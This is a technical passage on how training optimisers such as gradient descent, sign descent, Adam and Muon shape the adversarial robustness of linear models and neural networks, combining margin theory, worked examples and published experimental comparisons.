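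They describe each input by its frequencies instead of its pixels, using the discrete cosine transform, which is a rotation or reflection of the coordinates. Some frequencies have zero variance, so the data never contain them. The target is a linear function of the other frequencies, and a linear model learns it with the squared loss. Any weights on the unused frequencies fit the data equally well, but they matter under attack. If the model fits perfectly, the worst ℓ2 perturbation of size r changes its output by r‖w‖₂, and the expected worst-case loss is

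r²‖w‖₂² / 2

The gradients for weights on unused frequencies are exactly zero, so gradient descent leaves these weights at their random initial values. If there are many unused frequencies, these values can add a lot to ‖w‖₂. Initializing the weights at zero avoids this.

Sign descent takes the sign of the gradient at each pixel, which can introduce a pattern that the gradient does not contain. For inputs with three pixels, suppose the unused pattern is (1, −2, 1). The gradient (3, 1, −1) contains none of it, since 3 − 2 − 1 = 0. Its sign vector (1, 1, −1) does contain some, since 1 − 2 − 1 = −2. So every step with these signs changes the weight on the unused pattern by 2/√6, or about 0.82, times the step size. The loss does not depend on this weight, so no later gradient corrects the change.

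Ma, Pan and Farahmand analysed every sign combination for three pixels. The unused weight grows until the error in the lowest frequency starts to oscillate around zero. In their experiment, the true weights on the three frequencies were 5, 10 and 0, and the initial weights were close to zero. Sign descent's worst-case loss was 1.146 times that of gradient descent, within the predicted range of 1.04 to 1.15. Adam and RMSProp also fitted the data and ended with a higher worst-case loss than gradient descent.

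A ratio of 1.146 means that the weight on the unused pattern went from 0.02 to about 4.3 in size. Working through the sign steps gives final pixel weights of roughly (8.2, 6.4, −6.0), compared with (10.0, 2.9, −4.2) for gradient descent. The largest change in the output per unit of perturbation is then:

| Norm of the perturbation | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 10.0 | 8.2 |
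| ℓ2 | 11.2 | 12.0 |
| ℓ∞ | 17.0 | 20.6 |

Ma, Pan and Farahmand consider only the ℓ2 norm, where the difference is about 7%. Sign descent is the more robust of the two against ℓ1 perturbations, as in the earlier examples.

### The loss, the starting point and the coordinates

The starting point matters more under the squared loss than under the logistic loss. Gradient descent never changes the part of w that is orthogonal to all the training inputs. Under the squared loss the weights stay finite, so this part remains a fixed share of them. Under the logistic loss on separable data, the rest of w grows without bound, so this part eventually becomes negligible.

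For the same reason, Ma, Pan and Farahmand's claim that gradient descent is always more robust in their example depends on starting near zero. If the initial weight on the unused pattern is large and opposite in sign to the change sign descent makes, sign descent shrinks it while gradient descent leaves it unchanged. Wilson and colleagues' argument also requires starting at zero, because from elsewhere the gradient need not stay on a single line.

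Sign descent and Adam also depend on the choice of coordinates. If all the inputs are rotated, gradient descent from zero learns the rotated weights and keeps the same ℓ2 radii, but sign descent learns a different classifier. In the 101-dimensional example, a rotation can turn z into (1.414, 0, ..., 0). Every entry of the gradient except the first is then zero, so sign descent finds the same classifier as gradient descent and its ℓ2 radius rises from 1.095 to 1.414. Similarly, in the three-pixel example, sign descent on the frequencies would never move the unused weight.

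Even for a linear function, the relevant norm can depend on how the model builds the function from its weights. A fully connected network without activation functions is linear in its input, and gradient descent still finds the function with the largest ℓ2-margin. Faghri and colleagues point out that for a two-layer linear convolutional network, whose first layer applies the same weights at every position, under some conditions on training, gradient descent instead minimises the ℓ1 norm of the function's Fourier coefficients. The function is therefore most robust to perturbations measured by their largest Fourier coefficient. The margin theorems for networks use a norm of all the layers' weights together, so they do not directly give the norm of the function that the layers compute.

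### Bounds for two-layer ReLU networks

For a ReLU network, a margin gives only a lower bound on the robust radius. Take a network with m hidden neurons, d inputs and no bias terms:

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x)

The function max(0, z) never changes by more than its input does, so a perturbation δ changes the output by at most

Σⱼ |aⱼ| |wⱼ·δ| ≤ Σⱼ |aⱼ| ‖wⱼ‖₂ ‖δ‖₂

The product |aⱼ|‖wⱼ‖₂ is at most half of aⱼ² + ‖wⱼ‖₂². Adding this up over the neurons gives ½‖θ‖₂², where θ contains all the weights. The output cannot reach zero until the change is at least as large as the score. Because the network is homogeneous of degree 2, its ℓ2-margin γ₂ is the smallest score divided by ‖θ‖₂², and therefore

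ℓ2 robust radius at every training point ≥ 2γ₂

For the ℓ∞-margin γ∞, let M be the largest absolute weight in the network. Then |aⱼ| is at most M and ‖wⱼ‖₂ is at most √d M, so a perturbation changes the output by at most m√d M²‖δ‖₂. Dividing the smallest score by m√d M² gives

ℓ2 robust radius at every training point ≥ γ∞ / (m√d)

The same steps work for other perturbation norms:

| Norm of the perturbation | Bound from the ℓ2-margin | Bound from the ℓ∞-margin |
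|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 2γ₂ | γ∞ / m |
| ℓ2 | 2γ₂ | γ∞ / (m√d) |
| ℓ∞ | 2γ₂ / √d | γ∞ / (md) |

As with linear classifiers, the ℓ∞-margin gives its best bound for ℓ1 perturbations and its worst for ℓ∞ perturbations. For deeper networks, Ma, Pan and Farahmand bound the factor by which each layer can amplify a change in its input, then multiply these bounds together.

The two margins are on different scales, so the factors of m and d do not show that Adam's networks are less robust. If we replace every neuron with k copies and divide all the weights by √k, the network computes the same function, so its robustness doesn't change. Its ℓ2-margin doesn't change either. But the largest weight shrinks by a factor of √k, so the ℓ∞-margin grows by a factor of k. Dividing by m cancels this growth, because the network now has k times as many neurons.

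A larger lower bound also does not imply a larger radius. The earlier fragile and robust networks for 10,000 orthogonal inputs are an example. The fragile network has the larger ℓ2-margin, so the bound 2γ₂ is 0.01 for it and 0.0001 for the robust one. (The bound also holds with biases, which only add to the norm of the weights.) The bounds rank the two networks in the wrong order, and the robust network's bound is 500,000 times smaller than its radius of 50.

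Lyu and Li suggested that training for longer could improve robustness because it increases the normalised margin. By the argument above, a larger ℓ2-margin raises the guaranteed radius, but the actual radius can still fall because it also depends on which neurons a perturbation switches on or off.

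## Which steps of the gradient-flow proofs fail under Adam

The proofs that gradient flow produces fragile ReLU networks rest on three premises:

1. The weights approach a KKT point of the ℓ2 problem.
2. At such a point, each neuron's weights are a signed sum of training inputs.
3. The inputs are nearly orthogonal, so one short vector built from them pushes every neuron in the harmful direction.

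The neuron-alignment proofs instead start from the premise that gradient flow enlarges small weights in proportion to their size. Under Adam with ε = 0, the first two premises fail, the third no longer implies the conclusion, and small weights no longer grow in proportion to their size. The networks may still be fragile. In several of the examples below, sign descent's solution is about as fragile as gradient descent's, or more so.

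The theorems about Adam below are published, but the worked examples and the comparison of each gradient-flow proof with Adam are our own calculations. Most of these calculations use sign descent, which is simple enough to follow by hand.

### The two KKT conditions side by side

Take a two-layer ReLU network. As before, aⱼ is the output weight of neuron j, λᵢ is the multiplier of example i, and σ′ᵢⱼ is 1 if the neuron is active on that example and 0 if it is not. Write

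qⱼ = aⱼ Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ σ′ᵢⱼ xᵢ

and let M be the largest absolute weight in the network. The two problems then require the following of weight k in neuron j:

| | ℓ2 problem | ℓ∞ problem |
|---|---|---|
| qⱼₖ is not zero | the weight equals qⱼₖ | the weight is M or −M, with the sign of qⱼₖ |
| qⱼₖ is zero | the weight is zero | the weight can be anything from −M to M |

Biases follow the same rules, with aⱼ Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ σ′ᵢⱼ in place of qⱼₖ.

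The proof in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* uses the ℓ2 column at every stage. Each time, it replaces wⱼ with a sum of inputs and uses the fact that the inputs are nearly orthogonal. This shows first that every training example has a score of exactly 1, and then determines the sign of wⱼ·z, where z is the perturbation. In the ℓ∞ problem, only the signs of the sum's coordinates matter, and where a coordinate is zero, the corresponding weight is free. The inner products between inputs therefore no longer determine the sign of wⱼ·z. Frei and colleagues' proof for clustered data fails at the same point, as does their proof that the network is accurate on new inputs.

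In fact, the statement that every KKT point is fragile is false for the ℓ∞ problem. Take d = 10,000 and 3,000 training inputs, each of length 100 along its own coordinate axis, with half in each class. These data satisfy the conditions of the ℓ2 theorem, so every KKT point of the ℓ2 problem fails at a perturbation of at most a constant times √(d/m) ≈ 1.8. Now build a network with M² = 1/101 as follows:

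- One neuron serves the first example, which is positive. Its weight on that example's coordinate, its bias and its output weight all equal M, and its other weights are zero. It gives the example a score of M²(100 + 1) = 1.
- Each other example gets 200 identical neurons. Each has weight M/50 on that example's coordinate, bias −M, and output weight M or −M to match the label. Together they give the example a score of about 2.

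Only the first example has a score of exactly 1, so only its multiplier can be positive. Its score depends on three weights, all equal to M, and the condition does not restrict the other weights. The network is therefore a KKT point of the ℓ∞ problem. Its ℓ∞-margin is also locally maximal, because shrinking those three weights would bring the first example's score below 1. Yet changing the prediction on any training example takes a perturbation of length at least 48.

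Sign descent would move away from this network. The biases of −M have tiny gradients because their examples already have high scores, but these gradients all push the biases upwards, and sign descent ignores gradient size. By the time the largest weights have doubled, the biases have risen to zero and the network has lost the protection they gave it.

We can also follow sign descent from small random weights on the same inputs, in a wide network without biases and with equally many positive and negative neurons. Each weight affects the score of only one example. A positive neuron starts out active on about half of the positive examples. Its weights for those examples rise steadily, while its other weights stay near zero. The resulting network fails if we slightly raise all the coordinates of the opposite class, a change with total length √(2d/m) ≈ 2.6. So the ℓ∞ condition allows robust networks,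 but sign descent ends at a fragile one in this example.

The step-size schedule can change the KKT condition again. In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi extend their analysis of Adam with ε = 0 to homogeneous networks with step sizes proportional to t^α. They define a network's degree L as before and find three cases:

| Exponent α | What Adam favours |
|---|---|
| below 1/L − 1 | KKT points of the ℓ∞ problem, for smooth networks |
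| from 1/L − 1 to 1/L − 1/2 | the same, if the gradient's direction converges to a vector with no zero entries |
| above 1/L − 1/2 | KKT points of a weighted ℓ2 problem whose weighting depends on the training path |

In the last case, the ratios between the entries of v stop changing, as they do for a linear classifier when the steps grow fast enough. For deep linear networks, Gronich and Vardi prove that no single convex measure of weight size, such as a squared norm, can describe where Adam goes from every starting point.

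The weighted problem restores a version of the lost formula, with each weight equal to qⱼₖ/Dⱼₖ for some positive Dⱼₖ. If every input lies along its own coordinate axis, the inputs stay orthogonal after this reweighting, and the step about the sign of wⱼ·z works again. Otherwise, the reweighting can make inputs overlap in ways the original theorem does not allow for.

But the fragility theorems are about two-layer networks (L = 2), for which the weighted case requires step sizes that grow throughout training. Constant step sizes fall in the middle case, whose condition fails if even one neuron is inactive on every example. With three or more layers, constant step sizes lead to the weighted problem, but no fragility theorem exists for those networks.

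### Rotating the inputs

Suppose we apply the same rotation to every training input and each neuron's initial weight vector. All the inner products wⱼ·xᵢ stay the same, so the outputs and losses do too. The gradient for wⱼ is a weighted sum of inputs, so it rotates with them. Gradient descent therefore follows a rotated version of the same path and ends with the same ℓ2 robust radii. With Gaussian initial weights, the rotated start is as likely as the original.

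Sign descent does not follow the rotation, as we saw for linear classifiers. Here are two sets of three orthogonal inputs of length 2, multiplied by their labels, for a linear classifier that starts from zero:

| Signed inputs | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0, 0), (0, 0, 2, 0) | direction (1, 1, 1, 0), radius 1.155 | direction (1, 1, 1, 0), radius 1.155 |
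| (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) | direction (3, 1, 1, −1), radius 1.155 | direction (1, 1, 1, −1), radius 1 |

If a theorem describes its data only through lengths and inner products, its assumptions hold for both of these datasets or for neither. Such assumptions are enough to determine which classifier gradient descent reaches, but not which one Adam reaches. They could still support a bound for Adam that holds for every rotation of the data.

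The loss of robustness is only 13% in this example, but noise can make it much larger. The earlier million-dimensional data had 1,600 orthogonal cluster centres of length 1,000 and noise of standard deviation 0.001. If each centre lies along its own axis, a linear classifier trained by gradient descent gives almost no weight to the other 998,400 coordinates, because the noise in them nearly averages out. Its robust radius is about 25. Under sign descent, every weight moves at the same speed, including those on coordinates that contain only noise. Early in training, when all the examples still have about the same influence, all the weights have equal size. Their ℓ2 norm is then 1,000 times the size of each weight, and the robust radius is about 1.

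Rotating the data does not affect the assumptions about the centres and the noise in the theorem of Frei and colleagues, since the noise has equal variance in every direction. A version for Adam would have to specify where the centres lie relative to the axes, or give a bound for the worst case. Vasudeva and colleagues do the former in their theorem about sign descent, which fixes the positions of all three clusters.

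### How small weights grow

The alignment proofs follow the neurons from the start of training. Let gⱼ be the sum of yᵢxᵢ over the examples on which neuron j is active, with each example weighted by the slope of its loss. For a two-layer ReLU network without biases, gradient flow is

dwⱼ/dt = aⱼ gⱼ,  daⱼ/dt = wⱼ·gⱼ

Under gradient flow, aⱼ² and ‖wⱼ‖² both change at the rate 2aⱼ wⱼ·gⱼ, so aⱼ² − ‖wⱼ‖² stays constant for every neuron. If the two layers start balanced, with |aⱼ| = ‖wⱼ‖, they stay balanced, which gives a small neuron time to turn before it grows. The output weight aⱼ also keeps its sign, because it could reach zero only if all the neuron's other weights did too.

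Sign descent in continuous time replaces these equations with

dwⱼₖ/dt = sign(aⱼ gⱼₖ),  daⱼ/dt = sign(wⱼ·gⱼ)

Now every weight moves at speed 1, however small it is. For example, a neuron with 100 inputs might start with an output weight of 0.01 and input weights of 0.001, so that ‖wⱼ‖ is also 0.01. If every weight then moves 0.1 away from zero, the output weight becomes 0.11 and ‖wⱼ‖ becomes 1.01. The quantity that gradient flow conserves goes from zero to about −1. An output weight can also change sign, which turns a positive neuron into a negative one.

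*Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz, 2026) studies this difference in diagonal linear networks, where each coefficient of a linear model is a product of separately trained weights. For a product of two weights m and w, gradient flow conserves m² − w². The paper shows that sign descent obeys different balance equations and moves away from small weights faster. For two weights, a short calculation shows that sign descent conserves |m| − |w| as long as neither weight crosses zero.

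Suppose both weights start at size s and the loss pushes their product upwards with constant strength 1. Under gradient flow they grow like s·exp(t), so reaching size 1 takes 9.2 units of time from s = 10⁻⁴ and 18.4 from s = 10⁻⁸. Under sign descent it takes about 1 unit in both cases. With a product of three weights, gradient flow takes about 1/s units, while sign descent still takes about 1.

Jacobs and colleagues also point out that the ℓ∞-margin would be the same at every depth of these networks, although depth strongly affects what the networks learn. A margin theorem alone would not capture that effect. Their theory does not cover ReLU neurons, which can switch on and off.

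Sign descent also has an alignment phase. Once a neuron's weights have moved a distance several times their initial size, their direction depends mostly on the signs of past gradients. But the neuron turns towards a vector of signs instead of an average of inputs, and with ordinary step sizes the turn can be almost instantaneous. In the experiments that Min and Vidal ran to test their conjecture, the initial weights had a standard deviation of 10⁻⁷. A first Adam step of 0.001 would be 10,000 times larger and would immediately replace each neuron's initial direction, whereas the proof requires the neuron to turn gradually towards a class average.

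The missing sizes matter for the polynomial ReLU, which makes networks trained by gradient flow robust. Suppose p = 3, two positive cluster centres lie along the first two axes, and a positive neuron lies between them, at 40° from the first and 50° from the second. Gradient flow raises the neuron's two weights in the ratio 0.66 to 0.32, which turns it towards the nearer centre. Sign descent raises both weights at the same speed, which turns the neuron towards the average of the two centres, at 45°. Under sign descent, only neurons that start within about 31° of a centre turn towards that centre. The same calculation with more centres shows that, once a neuron has equal weights on several of them, sign descent keeps those weights equal for every p.

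The margin comparison also changes. Suppose there are 100 positive centres, each along its own axis, and 100 neurons whose weights are each at most M in absolute value. If every neuron points along the average of the centres, each centre gets a total score of 100M²/10^(p−1). If each neuron points along a different centre, the score is M² for any p. Averaging therefore has the larger ℓ∞-margin when p is below 3, and the two tie at p = 3. In the earlier comparison of ℓ2-margins, the switch was at p = 2. So for p between 2 and 3, gradient flow provably learns the separate centres, but averaging has the larger ℓ∞-margin in this example.

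The polynomial ReLU can still help under Adam, as it did in Min and Vidal's digit experiments, but probably for a different reason from the one in the theorem.

### Can a positive ε rescue the proofs?

In principle, the late-training fragility results need no new proof to cover Adam without momentum when ε is positive. This version of Adam leads to KKT points of the ℓ2 problem, and the fragility theorems apply to every such point. The networks it approaches are therefore fragile when the assumptions of both results hold.

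This argument has two weaknesses. The ℓ2 theorem covers a version of Adam that doesn't average gradients in the numerator, although nearly everyone uses that averaging. At the default ε, the training runs discussed earlier come nowhere near the limit.

Constant step sizes can make ε matter sooner. In the case where Adam favours a weighted ℓ2 problem, *Watch Your Step* shows that the loss shrinks roughly like exp(−c₂t/2), where c₂ is about 0.001 at the default β2. The rate hardly depends on the step size. By this estimate the loss reaches 10⁻⁸ after about 37,000 steps, and many training runs are longer than that. However, the update only starts to resemble a gradient step at that point, and the weights still have to turn from the direction they have reached.

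A small positive ε hardly helps the alignment proofs apply to Adam. When the weights are tiny, their gradients can be so far below ε that Adam behaves like gradient descent, but this can end after a single step. Suppose that the weights and their gradients both have size 10⁻¹⁰, with ε = 10⁻⁸ and a step size of 0.001. The first step is nearly proportional to the gradient, but its size is about 10⁻⁵, which is 100,000 times the size of the weights. The gradients grow with the weights, so by the second step they are far above ε and Adam takes full sign steps. An ε larger than all the gradients would avoid this, but the algorithm would then effectively be gradient descent with momentum.

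### The theorems one by one

The table applies these four tests to each of the main results. The last column is for ε at or near its default value.

| Result under gradient flow or gradient descent | Uses the ℓ2 KKT formula | Describes data by lengths and inner products | Relies on how small weights grow | Does a positive ε help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir: fragile on nearly orthogonal inputs | yes | yes | no | only in the limit, and without momentum |
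| Frei and colleagues: accurate but fragile on clusters | yes | yes, with equal noise in all directions | no | only in the limit, and without momentum |
| Min and Vidal: early alignment with class averages or single centres | no | yes | yes, with balanced layers | no |
| *Feature Averaging*: fragile on orthogonal clusters | no | yes, with equal noise in all directions | partly, since the output weights stay fixed | no |
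| *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*: robust with a polynomial ReLU | no | yes, with equal noise in all directions | yes, with balanced layers | no |
| Smorodinsky and colleagues: robust in the limit, but slowly | no | no, the inputs are −1 and +1 | no | it brings the slow rate back |

*Feature Averaging* does not need the conservation law because the output weights in its network never change. But gradient descent only adds combinations of training inputs to the hidden weights, which is not true of Adam.

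The last row is the one case where replacing gradient descent with sign descent clearly helps. In the two-neuron network of Smorodinsky and colleagues, the boundary (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂) has to approach its best position, 0. Late in training, sign descent raises both biases at the same rate, so the numerator stays constant. Each step also moves w₁ up and w₂ down by the full step size, so the denominator grows in proportion to the number of steps, while under gradient descent it grows with the logarithm of that number. With a numerator of 1 and a step size of 0.05, sign descent brings the boundary within 0.01 of 0 after about 1,000 steps, whereas gradient descent would need more than 10⁴³.

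A positive ε ends this fast phase. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the gradients shrink to ε when the denominator is about 18, with the boundary still about 0.05 from its best position. After that, progress is logarithmic again. The small network quickly reaches about 95% of the best possible radius but takes extremely long to gain the rest.

We know of no published proof that Adam or sign descent produces robust or fragile networks in the settings of these theorems. In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi cite both fragility papers and list the effect of Adam's implicit bias on adversarial robustness as an open question. Vasudeva and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had analysed how sign descent or Adam changes a neural network's weights during training.

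Their theorem, the closest published result, avoids the difficulties above by fixing the output weights, the cluster positions and the influence of every training example. Sign descent gives the more robust classifier in their example, but it gave a much less robust one in our million-dimensional example with noise.

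## Measured robustness of networks trained with SGD and with Adam

Convolutional image classifiers trained with SGD usually withstand noise and adversarial attacks better than those trained with Adam. The best evidence is a 2023 comparison on seven datasets. An earlier study found that neither optimiser was consistently more robust, and in a 2026 comparison of vision transformers, networks trained with Adam were more robust to corrupted images than those trained with SGD. All of these results come from ordinary training, without adversarial examples. They are weak evidence about implicit bias, because batch normalisation and momentum changed robustness about as much as the choice of optimiser did.

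### Five optimisers on MNIST and CIFAR10

Besides the linear analysis described earlier, Khoury trained 190 networks and released them all. Of these, 108 had ordinary training, with 88 used to choose the settings and 20 used for the final tests. The final 20 cover every combination of five optimisers, two datasets and two attack norms, so each result below comes from a single network.

Khoury trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR10, each for 100 epochs. Every optimiser started from the same initial weights. For each optimiser, Khoury tried a range of learning rates and, where applicable, momentum values, and kept the setting that gave the most robust network on 5,000 held-out images. The comparison is therefore between the most robust settings found for each optimiser, which may not be the ones people normally use.

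The main attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the input in the direction that raises the loss and pulls the perturbation back whenever it exceeds the allowed size. Khoury ran PGD with several step sizes and random starting points, added an attack that needs no gradients, and counted an image as misclassified if any attempt succeeded. The scores below are the accuracy under attack, averaged over all perturbation sizes from zero to a fixed maximum, so a perfect score is 1.

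| Optimiser | MNIST, ℓ∞ | MNIST, ℓ2 | CIFAR10, ℓ∞ | CIFAR10, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| SGD with momentum | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Adam | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| RMSProp | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| AdaGrad | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

After ordinary training, plain SGD beat Adam in one of the four columns, tied in another and lost in two. SGD with momentum beat Adam in two and lost in two. An adaptive method came first in two columns. Khoury concludes that non-adaptive methods "consistently produce more robust models", but bases this partly on adversarially trained networks.

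The largest difference was on MNIST under ℓ∞ attack. At a perturbation of 0.2, the RMSProp network classified 22% of images correctly, compared with 7% for Adam. The linear theory gives no reason to expect an adaptive method to do best under ℓ∞ attack. On CIFAR10, all the ℓ∞ scores were close to zero, so there was little robustness to compare.

### Three optimisers on seven datasets

Ma, Pan and Farahmand compared SGD without momentum, Adam and RMSProp, with three runs for each dataset. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and FashionMNIST, and an 18-layer residual network without batch normalisation on the other five datasets. Training lasted 200 epochs, without weight decay. They also tried many learning rates, but unlike Khoury they kept the network with the best accuracy on unperturbed validation images. The chosen initial rates were 0.05 to 0.3 for SGD and 0.0002 to 0.0005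 for Adam.

They then measured accuracy under Gaussian noise and under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks from a standard ensemble, at three strengths each. The table gives the strengths used in their main comparison, which differ between datasets. Each cell shows percentage accuracy for SGD, then Adam. For CIFAR100 and Caltech101, which have about a hundred classes each, an answer counts as correct if the right class is among the network's top five.

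| Dataset | Unperturbed | Gaussian noise | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.7 / 99.1 | 95.6 / 89.3 | 66.3 / 54.7 | 71.9 / 52.9 |
| FashionMNIST | 91.2 / 91.0 | 84.3 / 78.9 | 82.3 / 70.3 | 67.2 / 53.6 |
| CIFAR10 | 90.2 / 90.7 | 68.7 / 58.5 | 67.4 / 64.0 | 53.9 / 50.6 |
| CIFAR100 | 84.7 / 85.4 | 67.5 / 49.5 | 59.9 / 52.8 | 39.5 / 33.4 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 96.1 / 96.5 | 93.8 / 91.5 | 63.6 / 57.8 | 49.8 / 47.5 |
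| Caltech101 | 86.0 / 88.1 | 77.6 / 38.6 | 84.4 / 80.7 | 52.3 / 45.9 |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | 89.4 / 89.8 | 84.8 / 71.8 | 70.7 / 65.3 | 47.2 / 39.4 |

Networks trained with SGD were more accurate than those trained with Adam in all 21 comparisons on perturbed images, although Adam was slightly more accurate on unperturbed images in six of the seven datasets. The average gap on perturbed images was 13 points under noise, 7 under ℓ2 attack and 8 under ℓ∞ attack. RMSProp was also less accurate than SGD in every comparison on perturbed images.

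The full results include a few exceptions to SGD's lead, all at the weakest level of noise or attack. For instance, under the mildest noise on Caltech101, top-1 accuracy was 69.4% with RMSProp and 68.1% with SGD. The published averages over three runs include no measure of variation, so a gap of two or three points on one dataset is weak evidence by itself. But SGD's lead across so many datasets is hard to attribute to chance.

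Neither study tested ℓ1 attacks, the only attacks against which the linear theory predicts an advantage for full-batch Adam with ε = 0.

### Sensitivity to fine detail

Ma, Pan and Farahmand suspected that the networks trained with adaptive methods respond to image frequencies that carry almost no information about the class. To test this, they divided the frequencies into ten bands, from coarse patterns to fine ones. They added Gaussian noise from one band at a time to the test images and recorded how much accuracy fell. Each band contained the same number of frequencies, so the typical ℓ2 norm of the noise was the same in every band.

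Noise in the coarsest band hurt all three kinds of network by similar amounts. As the noise moved to finer patterns, it quickly stopped having much effect on the SGD networks, but the Adam and RMSProp networks often remained sensitive. On CIFAR100, these two kinds of network were highly vulnerable to noise in the sixth to eighth bands. The pattern varied between datasets, as one would expect if each has its own useful frequencies.

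This fits the earlier three-pixel example, in which sign descent put weight on a pattern that the data never contained. Real images do contain some fine detail, though. Adam's networks were slightly more accurate on unperturbed images, so they may have used fine detail that helped a little.

Ma, Pan and Farahmand's second explanation is that networks trained with SGD amplify input changes less than those trained with Adam. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. Their layer-by-layer upper bound on this constant was lower for SGD than for Adam on all seven datasets, for example 3.8 compared with 5.8 on MNIST.

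However, the size of the difference in the bound is a poor predictor of the difference in robustness. On CIFAR100, Adam's bound was 4% higher than SGD's, and its average accuracy under noise and attack was 10 points lower. On SVHN, Adam's bound was 34% higher, but its accuracy was only 3.5 points lower.

Comparing Lipschitz constants alone can also be misleading. If we multiply the weights and biases of a network's last layer by ten, its Lipschitz constant grows tenfold, but its predictions and robust radii stay the same. Larger scores can lower the cross-entropy loss, so a network with a lower training loss can have a larger constant without being more fragile. A fairer measure would divide each image's score by the constant, as the lower bounds on the robust radius do.

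### Batch normalisation, momentum and other checks

Batch normalisation rescales the features in a network using their mean and variance over the current batch. When Ma, Pan and Farahmand switched it on, SGD stayed ahead of Adam in nearly all cases, but the size of its lead changed a lot:

| Test | SGD / Adam without batch normalisation | SGD / Adam with batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, noise | 68.7 / 58.5 | 43.3 / 39.1 |
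| CIFAR10, ℓ∞ attack | 53.9 / 50.6 | 48.6 / 37.7 |
| CIFAR100 (top choice), noise | 41.3 / 24.9 | 19.2 / 18.2 |
| Imagenette, ℓ∞ attack | 47.2 / 39.4 | 48.9 / 31.4 |

In the CIFAR10 noise test, batch normalisation lowered the SGD network's score by 25 points, about two and a half times the original gap between SGD and Adam. It almost removed the gap under noise on CIFAR100, but widened the gap under ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR10 and Imagenette. An experiment without batch normalisation therefore doesn't show how large the gap would be in networks that use it.

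Adding momentum of 0.9 to SGD gave broadly similar results to plain SGD. Ma, Pan and Farahmand ran RMSProp without momentum, and its networks were about as fragile as Adam's. This suggests that averaging the gradient probably doesn't make Adam's networks fragile, and that division by √v is a more likely cause.

In the same check, SGD's robustness also depended on its own settings. Adding momentum without changing the learning rate made each gradient eventually move the weights about ten times as far, because past gradients added up. On Imagenette, this change raised accuracy under ℓ∞ attack from 47.2% to 56.4%, a larger gain than SGD's 7.8-point lead over Adam in the same test. On Caltech101, it lowered accuracy under the same attack by about four points.

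Ma, Pan and Farahmand also tested a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. They started from a model already trained with Adam, froze everything except the classification head, and trained the head on Imagenette for ten epochs. Under the strongest noise, accuracy was 91.3% with SGD and 88.6% with Adam. Under the weakest ℓ2 attack, it was 6.2% with SGD and 5.1% with Adam. Because every version used the same features, learned by Adam, this experiment provides almost no evidence about training a transformer with SGD.

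In the audio experiment, networks were trained to recognise spoken words. Accuracy on unperturbed inputs was about 85% with both SGD and Adam, but under a small ℓ2 attack it fell to 70.0% with SGD and 60.7% with Adam. SGD was more accurate than Adam at every strength of noise and attack. However, every optimiser used an initial learning rate of 0.1, which is very high for Adam and may have put it at a disadvantage.

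### Transformers, language models and Muon

A larger and more recent comparison found that the ranking of SGD and Adam depends on the type of network. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs and a small vision transformer for 300 epochs on the full ImageNet dataset. They tuned the learning rate and its schedule separately for each optimiser and used three random seeds. They tested the networks on ImageNet-C, which contains images with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions, each at five levels of severity.

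SGD did better than Adam on the ResNet-18, as in the seven-dataset study, but Adam did better than SGD on the transformer. Muon had the highest average accuracy on both. It led for every family of corruption on the transformer but was slightly behind SGD for blur and digital distortions on the ResNet-18.

These are accuracies on corrupted images, so they also reflect how well each optimiser trained the network. SGD often trains transformers poorly, which may explain much of Adam's advantage on them. Ruan and colleagues did not compare SGD on language models, because it does not train them effectively in their setting.

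They trained language models of 124 million and 354 million parameters with Adam and with Muon, then added typing errors to the test text by inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping characters. The models trained with Muon predicted the corrupted text better than those trained with Adam for every type of error and at both sizes.

Ruan and colleagues connect Muon's advantage to larger margins inside the network. They trained a probe on each layer to predict the correct answer and measured how far the correct answer's score exceeded the highest score among the wrong answers. At the transformer's final layer, the average margin was 3.29 for Muon, 3.13 for Adam and 2.74 for SGD. These margins are not divided by any norm of the weights or by how strongly the scores change with the input, so a network can have a larger margin and still fail at a smaller perturbation.

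Their theorem about Muon also concerns unnormalised margins. It describes a linear classifier whose classes come in blocks, such as breeds of dog within the block "dog". Each input has one part shared across its block and another specific to its class. If both parts are equally strong and each block has 100 classes, sign descent, which stands in for Adam, gives the differences between blocks about 101 times as much weight as the differences within them. The ratio for Muon is about 10. Muon therefore has the larger average margin at the same training loss, but the theorem does not give a robust radius for either classifier.

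*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports a contrary result for Muon. It measures how much the loss of language models rises under random perturbations of a chosen magnitude. In all 36 settings tested, the loss rose more for models trained with Muon than for models trained with AdamW. In the median case, perturbations had to be about 1.4 times larger to raise the AdamW models' loss by the same amount. The difference grew with the amount of training data. When the training budget was small, the Muon models still usually had the lower total loss under perturbation because they started from a lower loss.

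The two results for Muon need not conflict, because a model can handle one kind of change well and another badly. Perturbations of adjustable magnitude have to act on numbers such as weights or embeddings, while typing errors change the text itself. Similarly, Vasudeva and colleagues found that networks trained with Adam relied less on misleading simple features than those trained with SGD, which is a different property from resistance to small adversarial changes.

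The evidence that SGD gives more adversarially robust networks than Adam comes mainly from convolutional networks trained on small image datasets. We know of no published comparison of adversarial robustness between transformers trained from scratch with SGD and with Adam.

### Other explanations for the gap

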